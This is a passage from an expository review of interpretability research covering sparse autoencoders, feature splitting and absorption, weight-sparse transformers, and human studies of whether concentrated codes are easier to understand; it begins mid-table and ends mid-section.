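| Artificial | Penalty and five-step encoder | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| Pythia-160M | TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 0.398 |
| Pythia-160M | AbsTopK | 0.177 | 0.873 | 0.631 |
| Pythia-160M | Penalty and five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.797 | 0.375 |

For the ordinary TopK SAE on Pythia, the directions were fairly similar across seeds, but an overlap of 0.398 means that two SAEs agreed on only about 23 of the 40 active latents. Explaining an input by listing its active latents would therefore give a substantially different explanation with another seed. Nelson and colleagues also prove that two SAEs can share a dictionary and reconstruct equally well but activate different latents.

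The improved SAE recovered the artificial features almost perfectly, so the method works when the data are sparse sums of fixed directions. On Pythia, the same SAE had the lowest error but the least consistent codes. Nelson and colleagues attribute the inconsistency to training, which may settle on a different solution each time. Another possible explanation is that Pythia's activations aren't sparse sums of 4,096 directions, in which case there is no single correct code.

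The encoder is also part of the problem. Finding the best sparse code for an input requires a hard search, but an ordinary SAE computes the code in one step. Klindt and colleagues cite a proof that such a simple encoder can't achieve the best possible recovery, even when the sparse code is unique.

### Results from large models

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained three SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations from the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. The SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, and in each, fewer than 300 were active on an average token.

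Many of the latents had clear meanings. One responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the researchers had trained the SAEs only on text. Another responded to computer functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function. Latents chosen at random were easier for an AI model to explain than neurons chosen at random. Most of the latents tested weren't copies of individual neurons, since for 82% of them, no neuron in any earlier layer had a correlation with the latent above 0.3.

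Researchers can now download SAEs for many open models. Google's Gemma Scope 2 provides them for the Gemma 3 family, which ranges from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) used the JumpReLU SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, which expand 1,152 activations to between 16,384 and 262,144 latents.

The Claude SAEs reconstructed at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. Larger SAEs also had a greater share of dead latents, meaning latents that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. About 2% of the latents were dead in the smallest SAE, compared with 65% in the largest.

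Some concepts had no latent of their own. Claude could list all the London boroughs, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts were the most likely to be missing. An SAE had a 50% chance of including a concept when the concept's frequency in the text was slightly below 1 divided by the number of living latents, so finding a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens takes about a billion living latents. A combination of latents may still capture a missing concept. For example, a latent for large cities other than capitals and another for New York State would together identify New York City, but a reader would then need two latents for one concept.

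### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs also divide concepts into more specific ones, which researchers call feature splitting. The smallest Claude SAE had one latent for San Francisco, the middle one had two, and the largest had eleven narrower ones. In feature absorption, a general latent remains but doesn't activate on some examples of its concept. For example, a latent for words that start with S may not activate on "short" because a latent for that word activates instead.

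Both save on the sparsity penalty. Suppose a model represents a dog by one direction of length 1, and represents a labrador by adding a second direction perpendicular to the first. An SAE can handle this in two ways:

| Latents | Code for another dog | Code for a labrador | L1 norm for a labrador |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "extra for labradors" | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | 2 |
| "Dog other than labradors" and "labrador" | (1, 0) | (0, 1.41) | 1.41 |

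The two dictionaries reconstruct equally well, but the second has a lower penalty. Switching to it reverses the earlier rotation, with the new axis pointing along the combination. The second dictionary has one active latent for a labrador instead of two, so its L0 penalty is also lower.

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proves more generally that in a dictionary optimal for the L1 loss, no latent is active only when another one is. Latents for "labrador" and "dog" would break this rule, since every labrador is a dog. Absorption resolves the conflict by excluding labradors from the dog latent, and splitting does so by replacing the dog latent with one for each breed.

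Dorrell checked about 14 million pairs of latents in an SAE for GPT-2 and found no violations of the rule on the kind of text used to train it. The same SAE broke the rule on French and German text and on computer code. For instance, a latent for French loan words in English was active across much of the French text, including wherever one grammatical latent was active. So a dictionary that is optimal for one kind of text may not be optimal for another.

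These results mean that lacking a general "dog" latent isn't evidence that the model lacks a general "dog" feature. Splitting also makes the information less concentrated, because reading "dog" from a split code requires combining the latents for all the breeds, even though each latent has a clear meaning. This may be one reason the sparse probes of Mueller and colleagues needed about 10 latents per concept.

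Splitting can continue as long as some input activates two latents with different directions, because a new latent for that exact combination would reduce the L1 norm. With enough latents, the optimal SAE has one for each distinct direction in which the data lie from a central point. Dorrell trained an SAE with 30 latents on points that formed a cross in a plane, and it used only four, one for each arm. The yes/no concepts a and b also produce four such directions, one for each combination. An SAE with enough latents and a weak penalty would therefore learn the four detectors from the first section, with no latent for a or b alone.

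The theory covers an idealised SAE with a perfect encoder. It gives conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for a dictionary to be the best.

### Problems in the most active latents

Researchers usually rate SAEs by averaging over latents, which gives a rarely used latent as much weight as one that is active all the time. In October 2026, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, examined whether this hides problems. They evaluated more than 600 SAEs from seven families and sampled over 28,000 latents. For each latent, they calculated its dominance, which is its average share of the total activation:

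ρᵢ(x) = fᵢ(x) / Σⱼ fⱼ(x)

They then divided the latents of each SAE into quarters by dominance. To test how well a latent matched a single explanation, they had one language model write a short description of it. A second model used the description to rank three texts by how strongly they should activate the latent. Random guessing gets the full order right one time in six.

For the most dominant quarter, the ranking was correct 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The average gap is small, but 65.2% of the SAEs had one in this direction. The gap varied with the SAE's design. The dominant quarter did 5.1 percentage points worse in TopK SAEs and 1.1 points better in JumpReLU SAEs, though the JumpReLU difference wasn't significant. Zhang and Wang suggest that their JumpReLU SAEs may not have been sparse enough to show the problem.

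A low score could also mean that a latent's single meaning is hard to describe briefly. But the gap remained when the researchers asked for longer descriptions and when they compared latents that were active equally often. They also trained 210 SAEs on artificial data with known concepts, so they didn't need a language model as a judge. Dominant latents were again more likely to respond to more than one concept.

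The results for redundancy were clearer. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as near-duplicates if their decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median SAE, latents in the dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as the average latent.

Some of these duplicates divide a single direction by context, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, one latent responded to "the" and another to possessives such as "whose". Their decoder directions had a similarity of 0.74, but their encoder directions only 0.21. In the sample, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only 7 times. Adding either direction to the model's activations had nearly the same effect on its output. A researcher who looks at only one such latent sees only some of the contexts in which the model uses the direction.

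Among pairs of latents with similar decoder directions, 21.5% were active in largely separate places, as in sharding. In another 15.3%, one latent was active mostly where the other was also active. Sharding doesn't worsen the reconstruction or increase the number of active latents, so the usual measures don't detect it.

Sparser SAEs also tended to rely more heavily on a few dominant latents. In SAEs for GPT-2, this was true for 17 of 18 combinations of size and design. A stronger penalty may therefore switch off minor latents without separating the concepts in the dominant ones.

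### Making the model itself sparse

An SAE describes a model's activations but doesn't simplify the computations that connect them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to simplify the computations themselves by training small language models on Python code with most of the weights forced to zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix. In their sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 was non-zero. They also let at most 1 in 4 activations be non-zero at each point where the network reads or writes.

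With so few weights, each neuron can read from and write to only a few dimensions. Spreading a concept over many dimensions would take extra weights, so training favours storing it in as few as possible. An SAE only limits how many dimensions are active at once, which does not directly encourage using few per concept.

The researchers tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to end a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit, or set of connected components, that could do it while all other components were fixed at their average activations. Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary (dense) models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely reduced performance on the task.

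The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. In the first layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive value for double marks and a negative value for single ones.
2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark. It then copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string.
3. This signal determines which closing mark the model predicts.

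In another circuit, the model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would lower the average and make the model close too few brackets. Both the full sparse model and dense models of similar ability made this error.

In more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several nodes that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. The components of the quotation circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, while the main components of the bracket circuit have 283.

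The main drawback is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability. At a given model size, making the weights sparser improves interpretability but worsens predictions. A larger model can improve both, but the researchers had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a model that competes with the most capable ones.

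They also tried to use a sparse model to explain a dense one. They trained the two to correspond layer by layer, with small networks called bridges that translate between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar change on a different task had a weaker effect. Each bridge is a kind of SAE, so the approach may have some of the same problems as SAEs.

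Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) later studied single weights in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They set one weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a simple rule for when the weight matters, such as "near verbs of speaking". For the rule to pass, restoring the weight only where the rule applied had to recover at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to work on new text.

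By this test, 15% of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model were interpretable, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70M. In a fairer comparison, between two models with the same architecture that were both trained on simple stories, the figures were 9.6% for the sparse model and 1.5% for the dense one. Sparsity made a large relative difference, but most of the sparse models' non-zero weights still had no simple rule. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what the weight does.

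Other successors are still small or focus on efficiency. *Sparse Transformer* (2026), published in October, describes a five-layer model with a width of 256, trained on children's stories. Its neurons represent grammatical patterns, the states of characters and simple story conventions, but the model is too small to represent abstract reasoning or knowledge of the world. *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (2026) builds sparse codes, rather than sparse weights, into the network and aims to make the wide layers that these codes require more efficient.

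## Why concentrated codes are argued to be easier to interpret

Researchers use sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse models despite their drawbacks because they expect concentrated codes to be easier to interpret. They give four main reasons: each dimension needs only one label, a reader can study the dimensions one at a time, each input has a short explanation, and the description as a whole takes fewer bits. These arguments rely on different kinds of concentration, so an objection to one may not apply to the others.

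### One label for each dimension

Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares a trained network to a compiled computer program. The weights are like the program's instructions and the activations are like its memory. A line such as y = x + 5 means nothing to a reader who doesn't know what x and y stand for. The argument has two premises:

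1. A reader can understand a weight only by understanding the activations it connects.
2. If a dimension always has the same meaning, the reader can work out that meaning once and use it for every input and every weight.

A network is easier to understand when each dimension has one meaning. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars, and paws, so no single label fits it.

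Klindt and colleagues explicitly state the underlying assumption that a single feature is more interpretable than a weighted sum of features. For example, a neuron that responds only to elephants would be more interpretable than one that responds to both elephants and balls. They assume this because nobody knows the true features of real data, so an interpretability score has to replace a direct comparison with those features.

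*Disentangled Representations in Neural Models* (Whitney, 2016) calls a representation disentangled if common changes in the data alter few of its dimensions. In a video of a room, switching on the light changes every pixel but only one dimension of a disentangled representation. Such dimensions are usually readable because people think of scenes in terms of the same causes. But a dimension can also have a single meaning that people have no word for. The best independent factor for predicting stock prices, for example, might be a blend of public opinion, consumer confidence and the chance of a rise in interest rates. A representation that stored the three separately would be less disentangled but easier to read.

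Whitney's example is hypothetical, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Do and Tran avoid the problem by defining interpretability in terms of concepts that people choose in advance. Under their definition, a dimension is fully interpretable if it and one of those concepts determine each other exactly. This excludes the stock-market blend, but it requires a list of concepts, and researchers often use SAEs to avoid having to make one. Elhage and colleagues point out that some features seem incomprehensible only until someone thinks of the right hypothesis.

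### Readable latents in random networks

A latent can also be easy to label without revealing anything the network has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights. Some versions had the weights from before training, and others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones.

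For each SAE, a language model wrote explanations of 100 latents. It then used each explanation to judge whether the words marked in a text had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped. The scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave every word a new random embedding each time it occurred.

The control suggests one explanation, which is that a given word always starts from the same vector in an ordinary random network, and an SAE can pick up the trace this leaves in later layers. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. Latents from random networks tended to respond to one or a few tokens at every depth. In trained networks, the spread grew in later layers, as expected if the features there are more abstract.

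Earlier studies of one-layer language models and of networks trained on chess games had found a clear gap between trained and random weights. Heap and colleagues also found lower scores for random weights in their smallest models, but the gap narrowed in larger ones. Their result is consistent with the claim that a latent with one meaning is easy to label, since a latent for a single word is very easy to label. But good labels aren't evidence that an SAE has found anything the network learned, so Heap and colleagues recommend routinely including random networks as a baseline.

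### Studying parts instead of combinations

Twenty yes/no features have more than a million combinations. If the features act separately, a person can understand all the combinations by studying just the twenty features. Elhage and colleagues see no way to fully understand a large representation without decomposing it into such features, because its volume grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. In their paper on toy models, they add that this decomposition lets people reason about a model without keeping all of it in mind.

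Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, call the required property independent additivity. If e(z) is the explanation of a set of active features z, then

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Latents can be studied one at a time if their meanings add up, as "big", "blue", "bouncy" and "ball" add up to "the big blue bouncy ball". Otherwise, someone studying 25,000 latents might have to consider about 312 million pairs, as well as larger groups.

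The premise that features act separately is a strong assumption. An SAE reconstructs activations by adding up feature contributions, but the model's next layer may not respond to those features additively. Suppose a neuron in that layer computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1), where f₁ and f₂ are each 0 or 1. Neither feature has an effect alone, but together they activate the neuron. Someone who tests one feature at a time, with the other absent, will miss this interaction.

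A sum of explanations can also leave out which parts belong together. Klindt and colleagues give the example of a blue triangle and a red square. Adding up "blue", "triangle", "red" and "square" gives the same result for a red triangle and a blue square. A network that can tell these scenes apart must store the pairing somehow, and a list of the four features doesn't show how.

There may also be too many features to study one by one. At one minute each, the 34 million latents of the largest Claude SAE would take one person about 65 years without a break. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) hopes that features form families that can be understood together, as a large database can be understood through the pattern its entries follow. For instance, some language models seem to have neurons for particular words in particular languages, which could be understood as a single table of words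 and languages. Olah describes these hopes as very speculative.

### Features that need two dimensions

Some features, such as the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier, don't fit into one dimension. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found this circle in several language models, with the days in order. If Monday is at (1, 0) and each day is a seventh of a turn further on, the first coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday. The second coordinate differs for every day, but it changes unevenly, rising by 0.78 from Monday to Tuesday and falling by 0.54 from Wednesday to Thursday. Both coordinates are needed to show that each day is the same 51-degree turn from the day before.

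Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into statistically independent parts or into parts that are never active together. By this definition, latitude and longitude could be two separate features, but the circle representing the days of the week is one two-dimensional feature. The SAEs had divided this circle among many latents, and the researchers found it by grouping latents with similar directions.

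Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circle, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 such questions correctly. They moved the model's activation to a different day's point on the circle and set everything outside the circle's plane to its average. In early layers, this changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activation. The plane therefore held nearly everything the model used to identify the starting day, so a single SAE latent is a doubtful unit of explanation here. However, they found few other interpretable features of this kind, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

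They also suggested that the circle represents time continuously, because "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) dispute this in *Spokes, not a Ring*. When they moved an early activation in Llama 3.1 8B steadily around the circle, the output changed little near each day and quickly between days. Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. The phrase "very rainy", which is unrelated to time, caused shifts similar in size to those from clock times. The circle therefore seems to hold seven separate states. Seven labels could cover these states but wouldn't by themselves show the order of the days.

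The argument for studying parts can cover such features if the parts can be larger. Ayonrinde and colleagues use a definition that permits groups of latents that share a subspace, as long as a reader can understand each group separately. Do and Tran also let a group of latents represent one concept.

A known direction or subspace may be as useful as an axis. Olah points out that someone could rotate a word embedding so that its singular–plural direction became an axis. Having features on the axes therefore mainly saves the work of finding them, though it also makes the effect of an activation function easier to follow. Olah accepts that people could reverse-engineer a network without interpretable neurons, but expects it to be much harder.

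### Few terms for each input

Another argument is that people can keep only a few things in mind at once, and a sparse code has only a few active dimensions for any one input. The inactive dimensions add nothing, so an explanation of that input can be short. For example, if a later part of the model computes a weighted sum of 2,304 activations, the sum can have 2,304 terms in the original code. With an SAE that has 50 active latents, it has 50 terms plus one for the reconstruction error.

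Ayonrinde and colleagues note that researchers often use sparsity as a substitute for interpretability, which is hard to optimise directly. But the explanation with the fewest terms isn't necessarily the best. A code with a separate latent for every possible input would need only one term to describe each input, but that term would only identify the input.

A milder version of this problem appears in SAEs trained on handwritten digits. All the SAEs had the same reconstruction error, but they differed in how many latents were active at once. When many were active, each latent represented a small fragment of a digit. When very few were active, the latents looked like whole digits from the dataset. With an intermediate number active, they resembled pen strokes that several digits share, which makes them more useful as parts of an explanation.

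Short explanations may not be unique, since SAEs trained with different random seeds often activate different latents for the same input. The number of terms also doesn't measure how good an explanation is, because the SAEs that Heap and colleagues used for their main tests had 32 active latents for every token, whether the network was trained or random.

### A shorter description

Ayonrinde and colleagues turn the preference for simple explanations into a measurement. Imagine sending a model's activations to a friend. The message has two parts: the SAE's code for each token, and the decoder that turns codes back into activations. Among SAEs that are accurate enough, they prefer the one with the shortest message. If L₀ latents are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, the code for one token takes at most about

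L₀ (B + log₂ D)

In this example, which uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements, an SAE with 16,384 latents describes a 2,304-dimensional activation vector using 50 active latents. Each value takes 8 bits.

| Part of the message | Sparse code | Dense values |
|---|---|---|
| Which latents are active | 486 bits | none |
| Values | 50 × 8 = 400 bits | 2,304 × 8 = 18,432 bits |
| Total per token | 886 bits | 18,432 bits |

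The 486 bits are the base-2 logarithm of the number of ways to choose 50 latents from 16,384. (The formula above gives a total of 1,100 bits because it also pays for the order in which the latents are listed, which doesn't matter.) The sparse message is about 21 times shorter, but this comparison leaves out three things:

- **The dictionary.** The friend needs all 16,384 decoder directions. At 8 bits per number, they take about 302 million bits, so the sparse code saves space overall only after about 17,000 tokens.
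- **The labels.** A person also needs to know what the latents mean. At ten words per latent, the labels would run to about 164,000 words.
- **The reconstruction error.** The dense values are almost exact, but the sparse code isn't. If it misses 7% of the variance, a fair comparison would let the dense values be equally inaccurate. For independent, normally distributed values, that takes only about 1.9 bits each, or 4,400 bits in total. The sparse code would then be 5 times shorter instead of 21.

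Ayonrinde and colleagues make a similar comparison for GPT-2. At 7 bits per value, an SAE with 65 active latents out of 25,000 needs 1,405 bits per token, while the dense activations need 5,376. They acknowledge that this is slightly unfair, because the SAE explains only 93% of the variance. For a code with a separate latent for every possible text of 128 tokens, they report 13,993 bits, but their formula gives about 2,006. They seem to have multiplied by the 7 bits instead of adding them. At 2,006 bits, this code is still longer than the SAE's but shorter than the dense one, unless we count its dictionary of about 10⁶⁰² entries.

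Description length and sparsity can favour different codes. Suppose features A and B each occur in 10% of inputs. An SAE can use one latent for each feature, or three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both". The table applies the paper's formulas to this case.

| Inputs with both features | Active latents, two-latent code | Active latents, three-latent code | Bits, two-latent code | Bits, three-latent code |
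|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

Splitting always lowers the average number of active latents, but it shortens the description only when the features occur together often enough. Choosing SAEs by description length could therefore prevent some of the needless splitting that sparsity encourages.

However, a short description isn't always readable. A compressed file is shorter than the text it encodes, but nobody can read it directly, so Ayonrinde and colleagues also require independent additivity. Length is useful for choosing between codes whose parts people can understand separately.

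### The cost of selective units

Even if concentrated codes are easier to read, forcing a network to use them may make it perform worse. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, tested this in image classifiers. They measured how strongly each unit favours one class of image:

selectivity = (m₁ − m₂) / (m₁ + m₂)

Here m₁ is the unit's average activation for the class that activates it most, and m₂ is its average for all other classes. A unit that averages 3 for cats and 1 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. The researchers added a term to the training loss that either rewarded or penalised selectivity.

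Penalising selectivity in a ResNet18 trained on small photographs lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy, to about 25% at the strongest setting. In a smaller network trained on a different dataset, cutting selectivity by a factor of about 20 reduced accuracy by only about 2%.

Leavitt and Morcos tested whether the penalty had only rotated the selectivity away from individual units. They looked for the weighted sums of units with the highest selectivity and found that this maximum had fallen too, so the networks had learned a less selective code.

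A neuron can have one meaning without being selective for a class, though. A neuron that responds only to fur would be active for many kinds of animal and could have a low selectivity score. The results also come only from image classifiers. They are a reason not to assume that the most selective units are the most important, but they don't show that every kind of concentration harms performance.

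Elhage and colleagues had more success with language models. They replaced the usual activation function with one in which large activations suppress small ones. The new function leaves (4, 0, 0, 0) almost unchanged but shrinks (1, 1, 1, 1) to a quarter of its size, so it favours features that have their own neuron. This change alone reduced performance to that of a model 30–50% smaller, but adding a step that rescales the activations restored the lost performance. With both changes, the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation rose from 35% to 60%, although the gain was smaller in the largest model.

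The rescaling may explain why performance recovered, because it can restore a feature spread over many small activations. The network may therefore still store some features that way, which would make them even harder to find. SAEs avoid this problem because they don't change the network, but their latents may not match the units the network uses.

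## Tests of whether people understand concentrated codes better

If concentrated codes are easier to interpret, people should do better at tasks that require understanding them. Researchers have tested this with small image generators, vision networks and language models. The results mostly favour concentrated codes, although people can do well on some of the tasks without understanding the code.

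### Rebuilding an image with sliders

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, asked people to use a whole code at once. Their task uses generative models, which turn a short code into an image or other output. A participant sees a starting image, a target image and one slider for each dimension of the code. Moving a slider immediately changes the starting image, and the participant tries to make it match the target.

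Entanglement should make this harder. Suppose a code stores the concepts a and b from the earlier example. The starting image has a = +1 and b = +1, and the target has a = +1 and b = −1. In the plain code, the participant moves only the slider for b. In the rotated code, the participant has to lower u from √2 to 0 and raise v from 0 to √2. Lowering u alone weakens both concepts, which brings b closer to the target but moves a away from it.

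The researchers used dSprites, the dataset of simple shapes, and Sinelines, their own dataset of curves with 64 points:

xₜ = z₁t + z₂ + z₃ sin(z₄t + z₅)

The five factors are the slope and height of a line and the amplitude, frequency and phase of a wave. The dSprites shapes also have five factors, and every code had five dimensions. The three models were one that used the true factors as its dimensions, a VAE, and a plain autoencoder, whose training does nothing to separate factors. For each dataset, 15 online workers tried all three models, with five targets per model. A match required 90% agreement, and workers could skip a target after 30 seconds.

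| Data | Model | Disentanglement (DCI) | MIG | Targets completed | Difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.2 |
| dSprites | VAE | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.51 | 6.2 |
| dSprites | Autoencoder | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 6.9 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 4.0 |
| Sinelines | VAE | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | Autoencoder | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 5.9 |

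People completed more targets with the models that had higher disentanglement scores. The difference between the true factors and the autoencoder remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests. The differences between the VAE and the other two were less certain.

In a small pilot, three students described their thinking as they worked. With the true factors of dSprites, one identified all five sliders during the first question. With the VAE on Sinelines, another quickly found the sliders for slope and height but had trouble with the "squiggliness". This VAE had partly separated the line's factors from the wave's, so the student understood the more concentrated parts of the code.

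Ross and colleagues doubt another explanation for the results, that participants might find a match by luck more easily when a model can produce only a limited range of images. On Sinelines, the model with the true factors can produce every curve exactly, so participants had the most to search through, yet they completed the most targets with it.

Another weakness of the comparison is that an autoencoder differs from the true factors in more than its axes. Its sliders may have irregular effects or pass through codes that don't correspond to any realistic image. A rotated copy of the true factors would have isolated the effect of the axes, but the researchers didn't test one.

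### Why a simpler quiz failed

As a baseline, Ross and colleagues also showed participants an image and asked whether one hidden dimension was low, medium or high. To help them, the screen showed other images, which in one version were sorted into low, medium and high examples. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

| Data | True factors | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 0.75 | 0.61 |
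| Sinelines | 0.65 | 0.81 |

On Sinelines, people did better with the entangled model. None of the differences on the quiz passed the strict significance test, but the quiz clearly did not show which model people understood better.

The interviews suggest this happened because participants picked the group of examples that looked most like the image, without working out what the dimension meant. On Sinelines, the autoencoder's high and low examples were sometimes so uniform that matching them to the image was trivial.

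Some of the true factors could be hard to read from the curves. A phase just above 0 and a phase just below 2π give almost the same curve, but in the quiz, one counts as low and the other as high. Changing the frequency of a wave with a small amplitude hardly alters the curve, and changing the amplitude of a very slow wave can look like a change in slope. Accuracy was close to chance for periodic factors such as phase and rotation, and close to perfect for some others, including shape and size.

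A dimension can therefore represent exactly one factor and still be hard to read from a few static examples. A slider helps because people can watch the curve change and adjust the other dimensions at the same time. Ross and colleagues deliberately designed the quiz without these advantages, so its failure doesn't mean every test of single dimensions will fail.

### Handwritten digits

The researchers then used the slider task on images of handwritten digits, whose true factors are unknown. They compared five kinds of model, with 15 online workers for each. One was InfoGAN, which is trained to produce images that another network can't distinguish from real ones. Another was a β-TCVAE trained with digit labels, so that one control selects the digit and the sliders adjust its style. A match required 75% agreement.

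| Model | Completed, 5 sliders | Completed, 10 sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| VAE | 0.40 | – |
| InfoGAN | 0.51 | – |
| β-TCVAE | 0.62 | – |
| β-TCVAE with digit labels | 0.73 | 0.71 |

The gap between the first and last rows is probably an underestimate, because Ross and colleagues excluded people who didn't match a single target. For the versions with 10 sliders, they kept 88% of participants for the model with digit labels but 42% for the autoencoder, so the exclusions mostly removed poor results for the autoencoder.

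Ten students did the task while thinking aloud, and all of them found the model with digit labels more comprehensible than the autoencoder. They could name its sliders, and often chose similar names, such as "thickness" and "rotate". But all ten mentioned being able to choose the digit directly, so much of this model's advantage may come from the digit, which people had labelled in advance. The β-TCVAE without labels is a better test of unsupervised disentanglement, and its lead over the autoencoder was smaller and less certain.

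Participants who understood the sliders often set each one in turn. Those who didn't understand them moved the sliders back and forth while watching the percentage of agreement, and some completed targets this way. With the digit-labelled model, the completion rate hardly changed between 5 and 10 sliders, but the students rated their own understanding at an average of 3.6 out of 5 with 5 sliders and 2.4 with 10. Ross and colleagues suspect that people can't understand codes with 100 dimensions unless only a few matter at a time.

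### Neurons and learned directions in vision networks

People can't operate thousands of sliders, so tests of larger networks usually show them one dimension or direction at a time. In 2021, Borowski and colleagues introduced a forced-choice test for vision networks. A participant sees nine images that activate a neuron strongly and nine that activate it weakly, and picks which of two new images also activates it strongly.

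Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, used this test to compare neurons with learned directions in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. They found the directions by non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates activations as sums of directions without using negative numbers and, like an SAE, tends to produce sparse codes. For each of 80 neurons per network, they took the 300 images that activated it most and learned ten directions from the layer's activations on those images. They kept the direction that was most often the strongest as the neuron's counterpart.

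The 2026 revision of the paper reports three experiments, with about 130 participants in each after exclusions.

| Network | Matched categories | Correct, neurons | Correct, learned directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | No | 78.8% | 83.5% |
| ResNet50 | Yes | 76.2% | 85.1% |
| VGG16 | Yes | 77.1% | 81.5% |

If the weakly activating images all show monkeys and one of the new images is a monkey, a participant can reject it without knowing what the neuron responds to. To limit this shortcut, the researchers chose weakly activating images from the same categories as the strongly activating ones in the second and third experiments, though they thought this only partly solved the problem. The advantage of the learned directions still grew from 4.7 to 8.9 percentage points in ResNet50, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain it.

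Guessing gives the right answer 50% of the time. If a participant either recognises the pattern or guesses, the second row implies that people recognised it on about 52% of trials with neurons and 70% with learned directions. The learned directions were easier to recognise, but people could also recognise what many of the neurons responded to. The two kinds of unit had similar effects on the networks' outputs, so the directions weren't easier just because they mattered less.

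To measure how far each direction d is spread over a layer's p neurons, Colin and colleagues used

H(d) = (√p − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√p − 1)

Here ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights and ‖d‖₂ is the direction's length. H is 1 for a direction along a single neuron and 0 for one spread evenly over all of them. A direction split equally between two of four neurons scores 0.59. The average H was 0.40 in ResNet50 and 0.45 in VGG16, so ResNet50's directions were less aligned with individual neurons.

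Comparisons between networks can depend on whether people see neurons or learned directions. ResNet50 was more interpretable than VGG16 when people saw learned directions, but the difference was not significant when they saw neurons. The researchers attribute this to greater superposition in ResNet50. A rotated code would also make neurons align less with interpretable directions, even without superposition. In either case, testing neurons can underestimate how interpretable a network is.

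It's less clear how much of the benefit comes from sparsity. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* reports that even principal components are more interpretable than neurons in AlexNet, an older image classifier. PCA isn't designed to produce a sparse code, so some of the advantage of learned directions may come from fitting the axes to the data, which sparse methods also do.

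### What people score without any information

A later study, *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), measured how well people do on the original forced-choice test when they have almost no useful information about the feature. It kept the weakly activating images but replaced the strongly activating ones with images from the middle of the ranking. Participants should then have been right half of the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer.

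People can do this by eliminating the wrong answer, as in the example of the monkeys.

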